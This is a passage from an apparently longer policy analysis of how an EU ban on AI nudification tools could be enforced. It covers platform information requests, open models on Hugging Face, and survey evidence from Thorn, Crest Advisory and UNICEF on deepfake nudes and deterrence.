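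The Commission used this dependence on the first day of the ban. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. A request for information is only the start of an investigation, but these companies have European offices and a lot to lose, so they are much more likely to respond than an anonymous website.

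Unlike prosecution, cutting off a site's services can work even when nobody knows who runs the site. But it could harm legitimate sites if companies such as Cloudflare began to drop customers on the basis of a complaint. Sites can also replace some services more easily than others. Civitai replaced its payment processors with cryptocurrency, but a nudification site that no longer appeared in Google's search results would have trouble finding another way to reach millions of casual visitors.

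Some tools need almost none of this support. AI Forensics audited image tools on Hugging Face, where users can publish small web apps, called Spaces, that run an open model. Only 3% of the Spaces it examined moderated their own output, according to The Next Web, although Hugging Face prohibits nonconsensual sexual images. The EU ban covers any system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards, whatever its maker calls it. The Next Web is therefore too pessimistic about the ban's wording when it argues that bans aimed at named consumer apps miss these tools. It may be right about enforcement, because after an authority closes one Space, the model is still available for someone to use in another. At least two of the websites that Mantzarlis tested sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba publishes with open weights.

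### Who makes fake nudes and who could be deterred

Website traffic does not show who the visitors are or what would stop them. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, asked about this directly in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About 6% said someone had made a fake nude of them, and one in eight personally knew someone who had been targeted. Only 2% admitted to making one of someone else.

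The gap between 6% and 2% could exist even if most of the makers answered truthfully, because one person can target several classmates and some makers are older than 20. But people have a reason to conceal this behaviour, even in an anonymous survey, and a few teenagers claim misdeeds as a joke. When the true rate is low, both kinds of false answer greatly affect the estimate.

Only about 24 of the 1,200 people surveyed (2%) said they had made a fake nude, which is too few for precise percentages about their methods or motives. Some of those answers may also be false. In a hypothetical case where 36 people had made one but only 12 admitted it, and another 12 falsely claimed to have done so as a joke, the survey would still record 2%. The real rate would be 3%, and half of the people describing how they did it would have invented their answers.

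With that caution, the makers' accounts suggest that removing advertisements and search results for the tools could prevent some casual misuse without any prosecution. The makers said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media, which are also the services that the Commission questioned in December.

In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people already recognised that the images harm the person depicted, though this figure does not show how many knew the legal risk. Adults may be less certain of the harm. In a 2025 survey of 1,700 people by the research firm Crest Advisory for the British police, 13% saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and another 12% felt neutral about it. Laws could influence some of these people by showing that society condemns the practice, but only if they hear about the laws.

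A person who knows the law still has to expect to be caught. The chance of this depends on several steps:

Chance of being caught = chance the victim finds out × chance the victim reports it × chance the report leads to the maker

If half of victims find out, a third of those tell someone who can act, and half of the reports lead to the maker, the chance is about 8%. Doubling the sentence would not change that figure, whereas getting twice as many victims to come forward would double it. (These rates are invented, and they surely vary. In a school, where the maker is often a classmate, identifying the person should be easier than on an anonymous forum.)

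Laws are hard to enforce when victims tell no one. In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people said they would tell a parent if someone made a fake nude of them, but only 34% of victims had done so. Police reports would therefore miss many cases, and the number of reports could rise after a new law simply because more victims expected help.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported in February 2026 that household surveys in 11 other countries suggested at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of those countries, one child in 25 was affected. The total is extrapolated from the children's answers, and it leaves out those who did not know about the images or did not want to tell an interviewer. Repeating the surveys with the same questions would be one of the few ways to find out whether a ban had reduced the number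 of victims, including those whose deepfakes were made with a private copy of a model that no regulator could see.
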